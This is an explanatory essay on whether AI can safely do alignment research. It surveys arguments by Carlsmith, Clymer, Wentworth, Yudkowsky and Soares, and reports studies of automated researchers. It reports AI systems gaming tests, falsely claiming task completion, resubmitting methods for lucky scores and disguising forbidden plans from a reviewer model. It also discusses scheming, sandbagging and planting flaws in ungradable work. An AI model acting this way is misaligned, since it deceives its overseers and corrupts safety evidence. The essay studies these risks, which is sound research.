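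The objection holds as long as somebody has read the work and would report problems, or bad results appear before they do lasting harm. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its former leaders claimed not to have known about the fraud in its accounts. In 2002 the US Congress responded by making chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. They can do this without reading every invoice only because accountants and auditors can read them.

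A company that gives all its programming to AI may keep the same executives, meetings and reports, but have no employees who can answer a difficult question about the code. A willing AI would answer as well as it could and report any problem it noticed. But a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same problem, whereas 1,000 programmers have different blind spots, and any of them might object to something the others have missed.

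The minister can reasonably leave much of the AI's work unread. If it writes a program to schedule hospital appointments, patients will soon complain about mistakes, and the hospital can return to the old system. For a treatment that could do irreversible harm, she needs pharmacologists who have read the evidence themselves. She also has to keep training pharmacologists during years when the AI makes no mistakes and cutting their jobs looks like an easy way to save money.

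## Handing alignment research to AI

If the minister approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, she can usually withdraw it. People may be unable to withdraw a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals, because it could resist correction and would be better at planning than they are. Such a mistake could affect everyone alive and every later generation. The benefits of success could last as long, since a superintelligence that reliably did what people intended could help with many of their other problems. Alignment research therefore matters more for the long-term future than any single cure or proof. Several AI developers plan to have AI do much of this research, although nobody has solved alignment and people may not be able to tell whether an AI's solution is correct.

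### The plan

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models could help align themselves. Carlsmith said in a 2025 talk at Anthropic that the topic was "dear to the hearts of many" there (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*).

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that AI may soon speed up the work of making AI more capable, and that safety research will fall behind if it still depends on a small number of slow humans. He wants developers to aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he borrows from Jan Leike. This is an AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also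 build the MVP first and then get its help with the rest.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe one version of the plan in three steps:

1. Build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and look for faults in other systems, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Use these agents to gather evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, and gradually leave more of the research to them.
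3. Hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform people at every relevant task.

Each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming. If developers find the estimate good enough, they put the next generation to work on its own successor. The hope is that each new problem will remain solvable if the gap in ability between generations is small.

### Grading the work or the worker

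Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate research directly or evaluate the process that produced it. To judge a physics textbook, a reader can work through its claims or ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only if she thinks the suspect couldn't invent such a story. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could invent it.

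How well people can evaluate the research itself depends on what kind of research it is.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | They see whether the number improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Experimental | They test its predictions and repeat the experiment | Finding that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
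| Conceptual | They think and argue about it | Judging whether all the evidence shows that a system is safe |

The categories describe the evidence available to the judges, not how clever the researchers have to be. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions, so Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy and long-range forecasting. People have made some progress in both by thinking and arguing, but they have also disagreed for a very long time.

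Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. Researchers can look inside an AI model, change it and repeat a test at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a patient. He is less sure about automating conceptual research, but thinks that a lot of automated experimental work could help. For example, AI researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also train a model without recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other fields could use it to reach the same results.

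Experiments can also provide evidence about whether a model will stay accurate and honest on problems people can't grade. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test whether it stays accurate and honest at level 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust it at level 3, though how much depends on how closely the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2.

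Experimental work is harder to separate from conceptual work than the table suggests. Two laboratories might measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal. One gets 1 millisecond and the other gets 10, and other scientists replicate both results. The faster measurement may actually show how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells. Once somebody has thought of this explanation, experiments can confirm it, so an AI that proposes it is easy to grade. But if the AI reports that a study has no hidden confusion of this sort, nobody can confirm that by experiment, because they wouldn't know what to test.

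### Honest mistakes

The plan could fail even if no agent tried to mislead anyone. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute fear that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

In most sciences, people eventually correct such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory went against it, and the delay did little harm. In alignment, the decisive observation would be a powerful system misbehaving in the world, and developers can't safely wait for that. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the more powerful system.

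Combining the substitutes is also difficult. If five tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,100 cases. But if a quarter of each test's misses come from one assumption that all five share, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested, all five will miss it in at least one case in 20, even though each test's miss rate is still 20%. A developer who treats the tests as independent will then be far too confident in the combined result.

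Bowkis and colleagues expect such links to be more common in AI research than in human research, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. They also expect mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Training agents to win reviewers' approval doesn't remove the errors that reviewers miss.

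Some errors are already common on very hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These cases were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. Similar errors would be harder to catch in alignment research, where nobody knows whether an unsolved problem has a solution.

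### What the critics dispute

Wentworth advises people to become experts themselves first, which is harder in alignment than in medicine. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he says the expertise must be about AI much smarter than people, a narrower subject than current alignment techniques. No such AI exists to learn from, so he expects people's understanding to remain limited. He and Carlsmith disagree mainly about whether good tests can make up for what the people in charge don't understand.

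Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, they argue that people have no source of known right answers for training an AI to be good at alignment in particular, and could not check whether its proposals were safe. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who felt sure they were close to turning lead into gold and had no idea how far off they were. They also think an AI able to solve a problem this deep would already be smart enough to be dangerous.

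Carlsmith makes a similar connection but is more hopeful. He expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts, so developers should have that ability available for at least some time before they lose control. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a great deal of such work would be enough. They think the best living scientists are nowhere near a solution, so a million copies of them might just produce more alchemy. They would prefer to shut down the companies developing advanced AI, make some humans smarter, perhaps beyond Einstein's level, and give them years or decades to work on alignment. Carlsmith accepts that top-level research might not be enough and supports cautious work on enhancing people, but he doubts that the world would hold back AI development for long enough.

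*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, rejects a different premise, that progress in alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters assume this and therefore expect most alignment research to take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity. For example, if a critical period lasts nine months and each independent review of a safety assessment takes three, there is time for only three reviews in a row, however quickly the AI writes the assessments. The objection is weaker if AI can help institutions work faster too, but somebody would have to build and test the arrangements for this before the critical period began.

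### Training an AI to seek the truth

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer replies directly to the claim about ground truth. Clymer summarises the worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out": if people train an AI on research they don't know how to do, it will repeat their bad ideas in a form they like.

Clymer replies that graders don't need to know the right answer if they can recognise good ways of improving one's beliefs. They would ask the AI questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how a change in student loans would affect university enrolment, and reward it for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who smooth the ice in front of a moving stone but never place the stone on the target.

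Developers would train several such agents under slightly different conditions and put major decisions to the whole group. They could test the method by leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data. If the agents then made better forecasts than people, or rediscovered important results from the missing years, developers would have a reason to trust them on questions that nobody can grade.

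This is a good answer to the claim that people can only train an AI to repeat what they already believe. However, an AI could pass the same training by learning to make its reasoning look sound to people, and Clymer admits that this may well happen by default. His method works only if the agents mostly try to do the job earnestly at the start and keep doing so as the work gets harder, and he says developers still need research that can confirm that they do. The test on withheld years also covers only discoveries that people have since recognised as correct, and there is no list of such discoveries for controlling superintelligence.

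Critics commenting on Clymer's essay objected that he had misunderstood their fear. They expected the agents to produce subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work, and a grader may well reward such work. Clymer replied that the agents would learn to find subtle mistakes to the extent that people can find them. He relies on the agents' good faith for the mistakes that people can't find.

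Another commenter argued that developers could benefit from AI without trusting its judgement. Agents that can carry out a week's work in machine learning but have no interesting ideas might speed up safety research 5 to 10 times. By Amdahl's law, they would have to take over at least 80% of the work for a 5-fold speedup and 90% for a 10-fold one, even if they were infinitely fast. Whether they could depends on how much of alignment research consists of running experiments rather than interpreting them.

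### Ten problems with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI could mitigate ten known alignment failures that a program can score. These included agreeing with a user's false beliefs, stating known falsehoods under pressure, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After another AI approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they could not train the small model to copy a more capable one.

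Each score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores by taking their geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 43% but a combined score of zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting another.

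For all ten failures, the agents' best method also helped on a benchmark they did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted when another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour in longer conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150.

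Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The results on the unseen benchmark are more convincing, since the agents could not optimise for it.

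Another 30 runs, each starting from one of the human ideas, did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This does not necessarily contradict Wentworth, because people had already done the part that required their expertise: choosing the failures, defining each one and assembling several benchmarks for it. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others.

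In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated test of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The experiment is close to a single step of the plan, but the score covers only the failures that the AI was working on, and a successor could have others that nobody has described.

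### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that no program can score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote the papers grade the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives has changed beyond what it can handle.

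| | Ten known failures | Two open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the scores on given benchmarks | Write a paper good enough for a leading conference |
| Judge | Programs and AI graders | Authors of the original papers |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods | One paper per question |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Result | Better than the best human idea on all seven failures compared | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

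The agents again used Claude Opus 4.8, and each had processors for experiments and $3,000 for running the model. They did all the engineering without help. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and much like their own.

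The agents then abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that there was nothing to find, which the grader called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of the money they had for running the model.

An AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. An agent can see immediately from a score whether its latest change helped, but to act on a critical review it has to decide which objection matters most. These agents treated serious and minor flaws much alike.

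Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own views about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that model found better data. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on a larger set of papers.

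The graders, who had spent months on the same questions and already had their own answers, recognised these two papers as bad. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a bad paper that the graders would have accepted.

### An AI that wants to mislead its graders

The difficulties described so far arise even when an AI is willing to help. Alignment research can't assume that willingness, because it is supposed to find out whether AI systems have it. An unwilling AI could do the most harm in research that people can't evaluate.

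Suppose an AI completes 1,000 research tasks, and people can reliably grade 900 of them. A willing but fallible AI makes a serious mistake in 5% of all the tasks. The graders find 45 mistakes, so they can expect about five more among the 100 tasks they can't check. A deceptive AI can do all 900 gradable tasks perfectly and put ten deliberate flaws in the rest. Its record looks better than the willing AI's, so people will probably give it more work that they can't check.

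Deception of this kind defeats both ways of evaluating research. People can't find the flaws by examining the work, and the AI's past behaviour no longer shows how it will behave when nobody can grade it. A model may be honest on physics problems at levels 1 and 2 while planning to deceive people at level 3. It can do this only if it knows which tasks people can grade. A critic of Clymer's proposal pointed out that developers could keep this information from the AI only by severely restricting what it knows, which might make it useless for research.

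A hidden flaw in a cure harms the patients who take it, but if an AI with a concealed aim does alignment research, a hidden flaw in its work could give the next AI the same aim. That next AI would then help assess its own successor. The AI doing the research might also do harm without writing anything false. Carlsmith notes that it could hold back good research it was capable of doing, and people would conclude that the problem was harder than it is.

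Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. In ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. Some cases counted as more than one kind. None of the disguised plans ranked near the top. But Chen and colleagues think their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and another copy of the same model did the checking. Conceptual research would also have no unseen benchmark to expose an agent that had fooled the reviewer.

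Carlsmith describes three ways the plan might still work. Scheming might not arise in the systems that developers want to use. If it does, developers might detect or prevent it. Or they might get good research even from a scheming AI, an option he finds frightening and thinks would probably require strong methods for checking the research itself. People can't rely on AIs to judge whether they themselves are scheming. Someone has to establish that the first generation of AIs isn't scheming before its research can count as evidence about the second.

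Until then, developers can ask an AI they don't fully trust for results that people can check. Evidence of danger can often be checked. If an agent reports that a new model lies to users under certain conditions, researchers can recreate those conditions and see whether it lies, whatever the agent's motives. They have no comparable experiment for checking a report that the model is safe. The lack of a warning doesn't prove the model is safe either, because a scheming agent could hide what it found.
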